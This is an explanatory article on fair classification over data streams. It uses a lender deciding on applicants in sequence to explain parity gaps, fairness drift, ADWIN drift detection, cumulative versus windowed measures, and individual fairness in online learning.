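# Fairness in online and streaming classification: deciding on individuals in sequence and simulating fairness drift

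## Classifying people one at a time

Fair stream classification is the area of machine learning that studies how to make fair automated decisions about people who arrive one after another. A classifier is a program that uses recorded facts about a person, called features, to make a decision such as granting or refusing a loan. Most research on the fairness of classifiers starts from a fixed dataset. Researchers train the classifier on it, compare how it treats groups such as men and women, and correct any unfair differences before anyone uses it. This isn't possible with a data stream, a possibly endless sequence of individuals who each appear once in order of arrival, because the classifier has to make decisions while it is still learning, and the population may change in the meantime. The field is young. Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019), in *FAHT*, presented what they believed to be the first work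 on discrimination in stream classification.

### The lender's loop

A lender that takes applicants in order of arrival will serve as the running case. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the applicant at time $t$ by three things: a group $g_t$, a label $y_t$ that equals 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 if not, and the remaining features $z_t$. The lender knows $g_t$ and $z_t$ but not $y_t$. Its classifier $f_t$ turns the known part into a decision, 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The subscript on $f_t$ matters, because two identical applicants who arrive a month apart may meet different classifiers. One round goes like this:

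1. Applicant $t$ arrives, and the lender reads $g_t$ and $z_t$.
2. The classifier $f_t$ returns a decision, which the lender carries out and cannot take back.
3. The true label $y_t$ arrives.
4. The learning algorithm uses the features and the label to turn $f_t$ into $f_{t+1}$.
5. The lender discards the record, and the next applicant meets $f_{t+1}$.

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, call this loop "predict, diagnose and update". They treat discarding past examples as optional, since a system with enough computing resources may keep some and train on them again.

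The same loop is also the standard test. In prequential evaluation, also called test-then-train, researchers score each decision against the true label before the classifier learns from that person, and add up the losses. Every person is a new test case, so researchers don't have to set data aside. Cross-validation, the usual procedure for fixed datasets, repeatedly reshuffles the data into training and test parts, so a classifier would train on later applicants and be tested on earlier ones. Gama and colleagues point out that a prequential average over the whole stream can make a learner that did well early and badly late look the same as one that was mediocre throughout, and the test covers only one order of arrival. The total also includes the first applicants, whom a nearly untrained classifier judged, but a lender should count them because they received real refusals.

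The arrival of the label is the least realistic step. Cano and colleagues explicitly state the usual assumption that the lender learns, whatever it decides, whether the customer repays. But a refused applicant has no loan to repay. Even when a loan is granted, the outcome may take a year to appear, as Gama and colleagues note for credit scoring, and by then the lender has decided on everyone who applied in the meantime. Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*, assume that the label arrives before the next person does. Experiments can make this assumption because the datasets already contain a label for everybody, so they test an easier problem than the one the lender faces.

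### Final decisions, single readings, bounded memory

The loop contains three restrictions that papers often run together, although none of them implies the others.

Irrevocability applies to the decisions themselves, so it remains even when a lender has a complete archive and unlimited computing power. If the lender wrongly refuses an applicant in March, improving the classifier in June cannot help that applicant and can at most change how the lender treats later ones.

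Reading the data only once is a feature of how some algorithms are trained. An online algorithm starts operating without the complete training set, and an incremental one updates after each example. In the terminology of Gama and colleagues, however, an incremental algorithm may still go back to stored examples. Only streaming algorithms work in a few passes, typically one, with limited memory and limited time per item.

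Stream classifiers must also keep their memory use bounded, because a model can grow even when the algorithm stores no records. The standard example is the Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows from a stream and splits a leaf once the counts there justify the choice of attribute. Buschjäger, Gunasekara and Gomes (2026), in *Towards Stream Learning on Embedded Systems*, ran seven stream classifiers on 13 streams of up to 11 million examples and found that Hoeffding trees grew by a median factor of 7.37. They also tested two adaptive ensembles, which combine the votes of many trees. No configuration of either ensemble stayed within the smallest memory budget, 128 kibibytes, largely because the ensembles start out too big. Researchers disagree on what the bound should be. Gama and colleagues ask for a fixed amount of memory, while *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026)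 allows memory to grow at most sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the stream.

### Groups and gaps

To ask whether the lender is fair to groups, someone has to choose a sensitive attribute: the feature, such as gender or race, that defines the groups under comparison. Zhang and Ntoutsi take it to have two values, one for the favoured group and one for the protected group. Crossing the attribute with the outcome gives four sets of people: favoured and granted ($u^+$), favoured and refused ($u^-$), protected and granted ($p^+$), protected and refused ($p^-$). The statistical parity gap needs only these four counts:

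$$\text{gap} = \frac{u^+}{u^+ + u^-} - \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}$$

It is the favoured group's rate of positive decisions minus the protected group's. Zero means parity, and a negative value means the protected group does better. Two other measures also use the true label. Equal opportunity holds when, among people whose true label is positive, the groups receive positive decisions at equal rates. Equalized odds also requires equal rates among people whose true label is negative, so both the false negative and false positive rates match across groups.

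An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply.

| | Would repay | Of these, granted | Would default | Of these, granted | Granted in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 48 | 40 | 4 | 52 |
| Women | 40 | 32 | 60 | 6 | 38 |

The lender grants loans to 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default, in both groups. Its decisions satisfy equalized odds but have a statistical parity gap of 14 points. They are fair by the first measure and unfair by the second, and calculation alone can't determine which is right. Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*, observe that error-based measures rely on the labels being fair, whereas parity ignores any difference in labels between groups and so reduces accuracy where one exists. Iosifidis and colleagues add that meeting parity can mean giving positive decisions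 to unqualified people. Zhang, Bifet and colleagues (2021), in *FARF*, nevertheless chose parity because user studies in America found it close to many people's intuition of a fair decision.

Parity also has a practical advantage in a stream. The lender can compute it as soon as it decides, including for the people it refuses, whereas equal opportunity requires labels that may come late or never. Zhang and Ntoutsi note that the same formula can be applied to the labels in a dataset, where it measures a disparity that existed before any classifier, or to a classifier's decisions. Over a stream, one must also specify which people to count. The cumulative parity gap, for instance, counts everyone since the start.

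### Why methods for fixed datasets do not carry over directly

Researchers had developed many fairness methods for fixed datasets before they began studying streams. Most of these methods need everyone's data at once.

Massaging repairs the training data by ranking people by how close they lie to the decision boundary and swapping the labels of the closest ones until the groups balance. This ranking requires the full list of people. Reweighting compares how often each combination of group and label occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent, and gives more weight to combinations that are too rare. A stream learner can partly apply this method by keeping those frequencies as running counts, but the hundredth applicant's weight is then based on only a hundred people and can't be revised once the record is gone. Random forests also need the entire training set, because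 each tree trains on a random sample drawn from it with replacement. Zhang and colleagues call that infeasible when the learner must process each example once, on arrival.

Methods that correct a classifier after training require that training to be finished. One of them relabels selected leaves of a decision tree to close the gap between groups with the least loss of accuracy, but Zhang and Ntoutsi point out that in a stream those leaves may change later. Another sets a separate threshold for each group using a held-out sample. That sample has to represent the present population, and Gama and colleagues warn that one cannot always know which examples reflect current conditions.

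One compromise is to collect a large batch, repair it, and then update the classifier. Iosifidis and colleagues object that this treats only the discrimination within each batch, and that gaps too small to matter in any one batch can add up. They also point out that ordinary updates optimize for accuracy, so a classifier that was fair at first may not stay fair.

### When the population changes

Concept drift is a change over time in the joint distribution of features and labels, $P_{t_0}(X,y) \neq P_{t_1}(X,y)$. Suppose the largest employer in the lender's town closes. Applicants with the same salary history and savings as last year's now default more often, so the old classifier is wrong about them. This change in $P(y \mid X)$ is called real drift.

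Covariate shift is a change in who arrives while the relation between features and labels stays the same. If the lender opens a branch beside a university, its applicants become younger, but a 22-year-old with a given income repays as often as before. The classifier can still do worse, because it has learned from few young applicants. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, count covariate shift as a type of concept drift, which follows from defining drift as a change in the joint distribution of features and labels.

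Fairness drift is a change over time in the gap between groups, in the data or in a model's decisions. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses a narrower definition, "differential performance drift across subpopulations", which leaves out changes in the data alone. Suppose that a year later 60 of every 100 women who apply would repay, instead of the 40 in the table above, and that repayers and defaulters look the same on paper as before. The unchanged classifier grants loans to 80% of the 60 repayers and 10% of the 40 defaulters, which makes 52 loans, the same as for men. The parity gap has fallen from 14 points to zero, and equalized odds still holds. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that, in general, when only the share of positives changes, by different amounts in different groups, the error rates of a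 fixed classifier stay exactly the same, while other fairness criteria can drift. A streaming classifier, however, updates after every applicant, so the new share of repayers affects its next version and the error rates can change as well.

Fairness drift also occurs in real data. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found it in the dated records of 1.7 million surgical cases. The evidence for lending is thinner. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the parity gap by race varied between about 0.01 and 0.03 over the test years, and it shifted most in a period for which the researchers had simulated a recession.

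Many systems look for drift with ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, typically a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one. After every new value it compares the average in an older part of the window, of length $n_0$, with the average in the newer part, of length $n_1$. It signals drift and drops the older part if the two differ by more than

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1},$$

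where $\delta$ sets the tolerance for false alarms. The window therefore lengthens while nothing changes and shortens after a change, and nobody has to pick its length beforehand. The price is patience. With $\delta = 0.01$ and 500 values in each part, the averages must differ by 16 percentage points before this threshold triggers an alarm; with 5,000 in each part, by 5.5 points. ADWIN works on any bounded series of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues run it on fairness as well as on accuracy. Group measures make the wait longer, though. If a group makes up a tenth of the applicants, its own grant rate takes ten times as many arrivals to yield the same number of values.

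### The Adult and Census data

Most experiments in this field use two datasets, Adult and Census (also known as KDD Census). In both, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the sensitive attribute is usually sex. The first four rows below come from Lammers and colleagues. The last two follow from the gap and ratio they report between men's and women's rates.

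| | Adult | Census |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,842 | 299,285 |
| Features | 14 | 40 |
| Positive labels | 23.93% | 6.20% |
| Label gap, men minus women | 19.45 points | 7.63 points |
| Men with a positive label | 30.4% | 10.2% |
| Women with a positive label | 10.9% | 2.5% |

The gap between men and women in positive labels is much smaller in Census than in Adult because high earners are rare in Census. Measured by ratio, however, the disparity is more severe in Census, where men are four times as likely as women to have a positive label, compared with 2.8 times in Adult.

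That rarity makes algorithms harder to compare. A classifier that refused every person in Census would be right 93.8% of the time and have a statistical parity gap of zero. Iosifidis and colleagues argue that some stream classifiers similarly get low discrimination scores by rejecting most of the people who should get a positive decision. A low gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many positive decisions the classifier made.

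Neither dataset closely resembles the lender's situation. Nobody granted or refused anything, and a high income merely stands in for a benefit. The memory limit is also a convention here, since Adult has fewer than 700,000 values and fits easily on a phone. The people have no order of arrival either. Lammers and colleagues call both datasets stationary and say they used them because they lacked suitable ones that change over time. They made ten streams from each by random permutation, and Zhang and Ntoutsi had also shuffled theirs. Shuffling leaves no drift except by chance, so these streams test whether a method can learn in one pass but barely test whether it can adapt. Zhang and colleagues wanted drift, so they sorted both datasets by race instead.

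## What fairness means over a sequence of final decisions

Whether researchers shuffle a dataset or sort it, they have to decide which part of the stream a fairness measure covers. The choice matters because a lender can treat women worse than men for one year, do the reverse the next, and finish with totals that look equal. Even when the totals are equal, an applicant may learn that the lender refused her and accepted somebody just like her. Assessing her complaint requires a definition of fairness that compares individuals, because parity measures only compare totals.

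### Four counts are enough

Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Online Decision Trees with Fairness*, extended statistical parity to streams by letting its four counts run on. Their cumulative parity gap at time $t$ is

$$G_t = \frac{\text{men accepted by time } t}{\text{men decided on by time } t} - \frac{\text{women accepted by time } t}{\text{women decided on by time } t}$$

with men here as the favoured group and women as the protected one. Every decision adds one to exactly one of the four counts (accepted men, refused men, accepted women and refused women), so the lender can discard the applicant's record and still know the gap exactly. If it has accepted 300 of 1,000 women and accepts the next one, their rate goes from 30% to 301/1,001, or 30.07%.

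Several other measures also need only a few counters. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) lists the counters for three of them. The ratio between the groups' acceptance rates uses the same four numbers as the difference. Equal opportunity also needs four, but they cover only people whose true label is positive. Equalized odds needs eight because it adds people whose true label is negative, and it has further limits when the order of arrival is not random. None of these measures is defined until both groups have appeared. Cano and colleagues set the gap to zero until then, so a stream that begins with 10,000 men counts as perfectly fair until the first woman arrives.

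### The gap in the labels and the gap in the decisions

Zhang and Zhao write $Disc$ for both the gap in a dataset's labels and the gap in a classifier's decisions. These are different quantities, so we write $G^{y}$ for the label gap and $G^{\hat y}$ for the decision gap. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, the decision gap was 14 points, but the label gap is 20 points because 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay.

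The two are connected. If the classifier accepts a share $a$ of those who would repay and a share $b$ of those who would default, and these shares are the same for men and women, then

$$G^{\hat y} = (a-b)\,G^{y}$$

In the example, $a-b$ is 0.8 minus 0.1, and 0.7 times 20 points gives the 14. Now suppose the decision gap falls from 14 points to 7. The repayment rates of men and women may have moved closer together, halving the label gap, or the population may not have changed and the classifier may have become half as good at telling repayers from defaulters. A chart of $G^{\hat y}$ alone can't distinguish these cases. If a paper reports "discrimination" without specifying the gap, readers can't tell whether the data or the model changed.

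The label gap is also harder to measure outside an experiment, where the lender has no labels for the people it refused. In the example, 48 of the 52 accepted men and 32 of the 38 accepted women repay, so the label gap appears to be 8 points instead of 20.

### A zero gap made of two unequal halves

Suppose a lender decides on 2,000 people in sequence, with 500 men and 500 women in each half of the stream. In the first half it accepts 40% of the men and 20% of the women, and in the second half it reverses these rates. Over the whole stream it accepts 300 men and 300 women, so the cumulative gap in acceptance rates is zero, even though the gap within each half was 20 percentage points.

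| Cases so far | Cumulative gap | Gap over the latest 500 cases | Gap with counts restarted every 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,250 | 12 | 0 | |
| 1,500 | 6.7 | −20 | |
| 1,750 | 2.9 | −20 | |
| 2,000 | 0 | −20 | −20 |

If the lender had approved women at the men's rate in the first half, 100 more women would have received loans. In the second half, the lender approves 100 more women than it would have at the old rate, but they are different women, and those it refused in the first half still have no loans. Men who applied in the second half are disadvantaged to make up for an earlier preference for men that never benefited them.

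Chen, Li and Ye (2021), in *Fairer LP-based Online Allocation via Analytical Center*, describe the same problem in a hospital that has too few operating hours for everyone who needs emergency surgery. The hospital accepts only type A patients in the first half of the period and only type B patients in the second. Both types get equal operating time overall, but the rule is unfair to type B patients who came early and type A patients who came late. Chen, Li and Ye prefer a rule that admits each type with a constant probability in proportion to its rate of arrival. Since the hospital doesn't know those rates at first, they add up how far its decisions depart from the constant rule over time. When patients are drawn independently from one population, their algorithm keeps this sum to the order of $\log T$ over $T$ arrivals, so the average departure per patient shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

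Whether a later reversal repairs an earlier gap depends on what the decisions produce. Cano and colleagues describe a company in a bilingual country that is hiring a customer service team and wants the numbers of speakers of the two languages to differ by at most 10% of the team. The people it hires early are still on the team at the end, so it can correct a shortage of one language in March by June, and it makes sense to check the final total. Loans are different because one woman's loan is no use to another. The second half of the example counts as compensation only if women as a group have a claim on the lender beyond the claims of individual women.

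### Windows, periods and slow totals

A sliding-window measure covers only the most recent decisions. It shows the reversal in the table within a few hundred cases, but it takes a little more memory because the lender must know which decision to subtract as the window moves. For a window of 500 cases, the lender has to store only each person's group and decision, which takes two bits per person. The lender can avoid storing these records by multiplying all four counts by 0.998 before adding each new decision, so that old decisions gradually lose weight. In the example, the gap calculated from these weighted counts reaches zero about 310 cases after the reversal and is roughly −15 points at the end.

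Periodic measures are meant to match the way in which regulators work. Cano and colleagues note that regulatory bodies usually assess fairness after a fixed time or at regular intervals, such as every quarter or year. But "periodic" can mean two things. Under their definition, the gap must be small at the end of every period when one counts from the very beginning, so a lender that reports every 1,000 cases would fail the first check in the example and pass the second. If the lender instead restarts its counts each period, as in the last column of the table, it fails both. And if it reports only every 2,000 cases, it passes under either version. Within a period the order of decisions makes no difference to the result, so a lender could refuse every woman in January and make up the numbers in March. (Cano and colleagues also enforce periodic parity, by overriding individual decisions.)

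Short windows and short periods have their own drawback, because the gaps measured over them are noisy. Suppose a lender accepts every applicant with a probability of 30%, regardless of sex. Among 50 men and 50 women, the gap in acceptance rates has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so roughly one period in three would show a gap larger than that by chance. With 250 of each, the standard deviation is about 4 points.

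The cumulative gap has the opposite weakness. If the mix of men and women stays the same, and the gap is $g_0$ over the first $n$ cases and $g_1$ over the next $m$, the total is

$$G = \frac{n\,g_0 + m\,g_1}{n+m}$$

If a lender accepts men and women at the same rate for 1,000 cases and then starts accepting women 20 percentage points less often than men, the cumulative gap reaches 5 points after another 333 cases. If the change comes after 100,000 cases, reaching 5 points takes another 33,333, and by then the lender has refused about 3,300 women who would have received loans at the men's rate. The cumulative gap is just as slow to reflect improvement. A lender that corrects a 20-point gap after 100,000 cases still has a cumulative gap of 10 points after another 100,000 cases with equal acceptance rates.

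The cumulative gap is therefore nearly useless for detecting a change late in a stream, but it is better than a window at revealing small, persistent gaps. A constant gap of 2 points is hard to distinguish from noise in a 500-case window, but over 100,000 cases the standard deviation is only 0.3 points, so the gap is clear. It makes sense to publish both measures, since each can reveal something the other doesn't and both are easy to compute.

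### Similar people at different times

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar decisions. Dwork and colleagues, who proposed it in 2012, stated it in terms of a distance $d(c,c')$ between two people with features $c$ and $c'$. A decision rule $\phi$ is fair if, for every such pair,

$$|\phi(c)-\phi(c')| \le K\,d(c,c')$$

where the constant $K$ sets how quickly treatment may change as people become less alike. The decision has to be a matter of degree, such as the size of a loan or the probability of getting one. With a strict cut-off at a credit score of 50, applicants who score 49 and 50 are almost identical, and one gets everything while the other gets nothing. If one point of score may change the probability of acceptance by at most 5 percentage points, the lender has to spread the rise from 0 to 1 over at least 20 points of score.

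The definition says nothing about time. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, propose two ways to add it. Write $x_t$ for the decision at time $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better for the applicant. Fairness across time applies the condition to every pair of people, whenever they arrive:

$$|x_t - x_{t'}| \le K\,d(c_t,c_{t'}) \quad \text{for all } t' \neq t$$

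Fairness in hindsight compares each person only with those who came before, and only in one direction:

$$x_t \ge x_{t'} - K\,d(c_t,c_{t'}) \quad \text{for all } t' \le t$$

An applicant may therefore do better than similar people did in the past but not noticeably worse. The idea resembles legal precedent, and Gupta and Kamble also cite evidence that customers judge a price by what others paid before. If person A gets a small loan in March and an identical person B gets a large one in June, the bank could still defend its March decision, because it had not yet lent more to anyone like A.

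How much these rules cost a lender depends on what it has to learn. Regret is a learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor chosen with hindsight. The average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions $T$, as $\sqrt{T}$ does, but not if it grows in proportion to $T$. Gupta and Kamble measure profit instead of errors, and their benchmark is the best individually fair rule for a bank that already knows how each type of applicant repays. Neither rule costs such a bank anything in the long run, because it can adopt that best rule on the first day.

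A bank that has to learn does much worse under fairness across time. Suppose it enters a new market, sees only the applicants' ages, and doesn't know whether the young default more or less often than the old. Its first applicant is 18 and gets a loan of size $M$, so every later 18-year-old must get $M$ too. The bank forgoes profit on each of them if $M$ is small and the young repay well, and loses money on each if $M$ is large and they default. Gupta and Kamble prove that regret proportional to $T$ is unavoidable whenever two possible repayment patterns have different best rules, which covers nearly every case where there is something to learn.

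Under fairness in hindsight, the bank can start with low offers and raise them later. The Cautious Fair Exploration algorithm gives everyone the same small loan $\epsilon$ until one hypothesis about repayment is $T$ times as likely as every rival. It then switches permanently to the best fair rule for that hypothesis, with $\epsilon$ as a guaranteed minimum. No one does worse than a similar earlier applicant, because offers are equal before the switch, follow one fair rule after it, and never drop at the switch itself.

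The choice of $\epsilon$ is delicate. Small loans are cheap mistakes, but they reveal little, since almost anyone can repay a tiny loan. If the information per applicant shrinks like $\epsilon^M$, where $M$ is now an exponent that depends on the market, then regret is at most of the order

$$\frac{\log T}{\epsilon^{M}} + T\epsilon$$

The first term is the regret from the trial phase. The second is the regret from lending at least $\epsilon$ to everyone afterwards, including people who will probably default. Setting $\epsilon = T^{-1/(M+1)}$ balances the two and gives regret of order $T^{M/(M+1)}\log T$. With a million applicants and $M=1$, the trial loans are a thousandth of the maximum and the trial lasts for about 14,000 people, ignoring constants. If small loans are as informative as large ones, $M$ is 0 and the regret is only of order $\log T$. Gupta and Kamble also construct cases in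 which no policy that is fair in hindsight can do essentially better. In one of these, a bank without the fairness constraint could learn everything from the outcome of a single full-sized loan and never lose more than one unit.

These theorems assume that the relation between features and repayment never changes. Under concept drift, fairness in hindsight lets the lender raise its offers to applicants with the same features but never lower them. If the town's largest employer closes and people with a given salary history start to default, the lender still can't offer them less than it offered earlier applicants with that history. Gupta and Kamble let $K$ grow with the time between two decisions, so that old decisions constrain new ones less. This doesn't help when applicants are identical, because the distance between them is zero, so $K$ times the distance is zero however large $K$ gets.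 To lower its offers, the lender would have to include economic conditions when it measures how similar two applicants are.

### Learning what counts as similar

All of this takes the distance $d$ as given, but in practice hardly anyone can write it down. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) starts from a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't quantify it. In each round the learner sees the features of $k$ people and selects one of them at random, with probabilities it chooses. (An extension lets it select any number.) The expected reward is a linear function of the selected person's features, with unknown coefficients, and the learner sees only that person's reward. A fairness oracle, standing in for the regulator, then lists every pair in the round whose probabilities differed by more than their distance allows, but doesn't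 report by how much.

Gillen and colleagues assume that the unknown distance is a Mahalanobis distance, $\lVert Ax_1 - Ax_2\rVert$ for some matrix $A$. This is ordinary straight-line distance after stretching and mixing the features, and features that should not matter can have weight zero. The square of this distance is linear in the entries of $A^{\top}A$, which makes it learnable. The algorithm estimates the distance for each pair, then picks the probabilities with the highest estimated reward within the limits set by those distances. If the oracle objects to a pair, the estimate was too large. If a limit was binding and the oracle did not object, the estimate was not too large. Using only these yes-or-no answers, the algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ relative to the best fair policy, and the number of rounds with a violation larger than $\epsilon$ is at most of order $k^2d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$.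 These bounds scale very well with time, but with $k = 10$ people per round and $d = 14$ features, $k^2d^2$ is already 19,600, so the guarantee means little in a short stream.

Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, require much less from the overseer, an auditor who names one unfairly treated pair per round, if there is one. The distance needn't have any particular form and may change from round to round. The learner does see the true label of everyone in the round, including those it refused. For each reported pair, the method adds several copies of the better-treated person with label 0 and the same number of copies of the worse-treated person with label 1 to the training data, which pulls their predictions together. It then passes all the data to an ordinary online classifier. Both the regret and the number of rounds with a violation grow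 like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

The bound on violations holds under a condition added in the 2022 version, which corrects an error in the original proof. The learner minimizes errors plus a penalty for unfairness, and its loss is compared with that of the best policy that is fair in every round. An unfair learner may be more accurate than any fair policy, which makes its regret negative. Suppose the best fair policy makes 300 errors in 1,000 rounds, the learner makes 200, and each violation counts as much as one error. The learner could then commit 100 violations without its combined loss exceeding that of the fair policy, and it could continue at that rate indefinitely. A higher penalty removes the problem for the rounds in which violations occur, but accuracy gained in the other rounds can still offset the violations. The corrected theorem therefore subtracts a quantity $R$,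 the learner's errors minus the fair policy's errors over the rounds without a violation, and Bechavod and colleagues assume that $R \ge 0$. They argue that $R$ should not be very negative if the auditor's views fit the prediction task or if the rounds resemble one another. Both conditions are reasonable for a stable population, but the second fails when the stream drifts.

Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, deal with negative regret by raising the penalty for a violation, which grows like $T^{1/5}$. Since the learner can avoid at most $k$ errors per round, or $kT$ in all, the gain in accuracy can offset at most the order of $T^{4/5}$ violations. The paper also removes the least realistic assumption by letting the learner see repayment only for the people it accepts. It replaces the single auditor with a panel, and a pair counts as unfairly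 treated when a chosen share of the panel objects.

In *Monotone Individual Fairness*, Bechavod (2024) adjusts the penalty for fairness violations as the stream goes on and allows any rule for combining the panel's opinions, as long as an extra objection never cancels a complaint. The table shows how the guaranteed bounds grow with the number of rounds, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and the effect of round size.

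| | Outcomes the learner sees | Complaints | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillen and colleagues | Selected people | Every violated pair | $T^{1/2}$ | $\log T$ |
| Bechavod and colleagues | Everyone | One pair, one auditor | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ if $R \ge 0$ |
| Bechavod and Roth, slow algorithm | Accepted people | One pair, panel | $T^{4/5}$ | $T^{4/5}$ |
| Bechavod and Roth, efficient algorithm | Accepted people | One pair, panel | $T^{41/45}$ | $T^{41/45}$ |
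| Bechavod | Everyone | Panel | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| Bechavod | Accepted people | Panel | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ |

All these rates are sublinear, but they can still allow many violations. Over a million rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000, $T^{5/6}$ is 100,000 and $T^{41/45}$ is about 293,000. Even if every omitted constant were 1, Bechavod's guarantee for the more realistic setting, where refused applicants' outcomes stay hidden, would allow an unfairly treated pair in a tenth of those rounds.

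An auditor's judgment also depends on whether they see the policy's probabilities or only the classifier drawn from it. Suppose a lender tosses a fair coin to choose between two classifiers, one of which accepts only the first of two similar applicants and the other only the second. Each applicant has a one-half probability of acceptance, so the policy is individually fair, but an auditor who saw only the chosen classifier would object every time. Bechavod and Roth prove that the gap between the two assessments can be this extreme. Their efficient algorithm therefore samples classifiers repeatedly to estimate the probabilities and shows those estimates to the panel. This protects the learner from false complaints, although one of the two similar applicants is still rejected.

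### Two identical applicants, 100 days apart

In every entry of the table, the learner has to treat people alike only if they arrive in the same round. When people arrive one at a time, each round contains only one person, so the requirement has no effect. These theorems therefore apply to a lender that decides in batches, for instance on everyone who applied that day.

Suppose two people with identical features apply for a loan 100 days apart, and the model has been updated many times in between. It gives one a 30% chance of approval and the other a 60% chance.

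| Requirement | 30%, then 60% | 60%, then 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness across time | Breach | Breach |
| Fairness in hindsight | No breach | Breach |
| Similar treatment within a round | No comparison | No comparison |
| Statistical parity | No comparison | No comparison |

Statistical parity doesn't compare the pair, because both belong to the same group and it only counts how many members of each group the lender accepts. Gupta and Kamble describe a proposal by Heidari and Krause that falls between the extremes. It requires similar decisions for similar people who arrive within a fixed number of time periods of each other. With a 30-day window, this rule wouldn't apply to the pair, and with a 120-day window, it would treat them as fairness across time does. According to Chen and colleagues, the proposal doesn't slow learning significantly.

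Gillen and colleagues give two reasons for comparing people only within a round. First, an algorithm should be able to improve without being bound by decisions it made with almost no information. Second, if the constraint applied across rounds, no algorithm could guarantee both diminishing regret and a sublinear number of violations. Bechavod cites Gupta and Kamble's linear regret result to support the same restriction.

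The first reason is convincing when the model has learned more. A lender that underestimated the earlier applicant shouldn't have to underestimate the later one. It is less convincing when the chance falls from 60% to 30%, because the later applicant can point to someone with the same record who was treated better. Whether that is unfair depends on why the model changed. If defaults among such people have really risen, the later applicant is a higher risk despite having the same record. If the model changed because of random variation in the last few hundred people it trained on, the later applicant has a good complaint, which is covered only by the requirements that compare decisions made at different times.

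Bechavod and colleagues show that if applicants are independent draws from one population, the average of all the versions the learner has used is nearly fair for almost all pairs of people, whether or not they ever applied together. After $T$ rounds, both the extra tolerance and the share of exceptional pairs are of the order of $T^{-1/4}$, or about 3% for a million rounds. This result applies to a lender that, after those million rounds, picks one of its past versions at random for each new applicant. It does not cover the person who applied on day 1, who faced only version 1.

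### Comparing with people whose records are gone

To directly check fairness across time or in hindsight, the lender needs the features and decision of every past applicant. A stream learner has discarded these records. More memory would not help if the lender deletes them for privacy reasons.

It can avoid the conflict when there are few distinct types of applicant. In one of their proofs, Gupta and Kamble use a floor $\ell_t(c)$, the lowest decision that someone of type $c$ may receive at time $t$ given everything that came before. The lender can update the floors after each decision and then forget the person:

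$$\ell_{t+1}(c) = \max\{\ell_t(c),\; x_t - K\,d(c_t,c)\}$$

Suppose the lender sorts applicants into ten score bands and may change its offer by at most 0.1 from one band to the next. If somebody in band 5 gets 0.6, the floor becomes at least 0.6 in band 5, at least 0.5 in bands 4 and 6, and so on. The lender can store these ten floors instead of the whole history of decisions. Fairness across time also needs a ceiling for each band, which makes twenty numbers. The rule is harsh when decisions are yes or no, because once the lender has accepted one person of a given type, it must accept everyone of that type from then on, even if the first acceptance was a barely trained model's error.

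The table of floors becomes unmanageable with detailed features, since 40 yes-or-no questions distinguish about a trillion types. The table also isn't perfectly private, because if only one person of a rare type has applied, the floor for that type may reveal what that person received.

A lender can also avoid the conflict by using one fixed, individually fair rule. This satisfies both requirements automatically, because every past applicant met the same rule, but the lender gives up learning. Cautious Fair Exploration comes close to this: it changes its rule only once and otherwise needs only a running likelihood for each hypothesis. A lender could also keep old versions of its model instead of old records. It can then run the version from 100 days ago on today's applicant to find out what an identical person would have been offered then, without knowing whether such a person existed. However,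 the archive of models keeps growing, and the constraint is stricter than necessary because it also protects comparisons with people who never applied.

If people are compared only within a round, the fairness check doesn't need past records, but the learning algorithm may still need them. The efficient methods in the papers by Bechavod and co-authors are versions of "follow the perturbed leader". In each round they add random fake examples to everything observed so far and find the classifier that does best on the combined data, so they store everyone's records. The alternative is to store only a weight for each candidate classifier. This satisfies the no-records rule, but memory grows with the number of candidates, and a class defined by 20 yes-or-no choices has over a million. None of these methods suits a small-memory stream learner as it stands.

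### The case for group and for individual measures

The main argument against group measures is that they constrain only averages. Bechavod and Roth say that they therefore guarantee little to individuals, and the 2,000-case example supports this. Group measures can also miss unfairness to smaller groups. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men as applicants, and accepts all the young women and older men and no one else. Men and women have the same acceptance rate, as do young and old, but every older woman is refused. Gillen and colleagues mention this problem, known as fairness gerrymandering, as one of the main weaknesses of group definitions. Checking more combinations of attributes helps, but each combination needs its own counts, and these take longer to accumulate.

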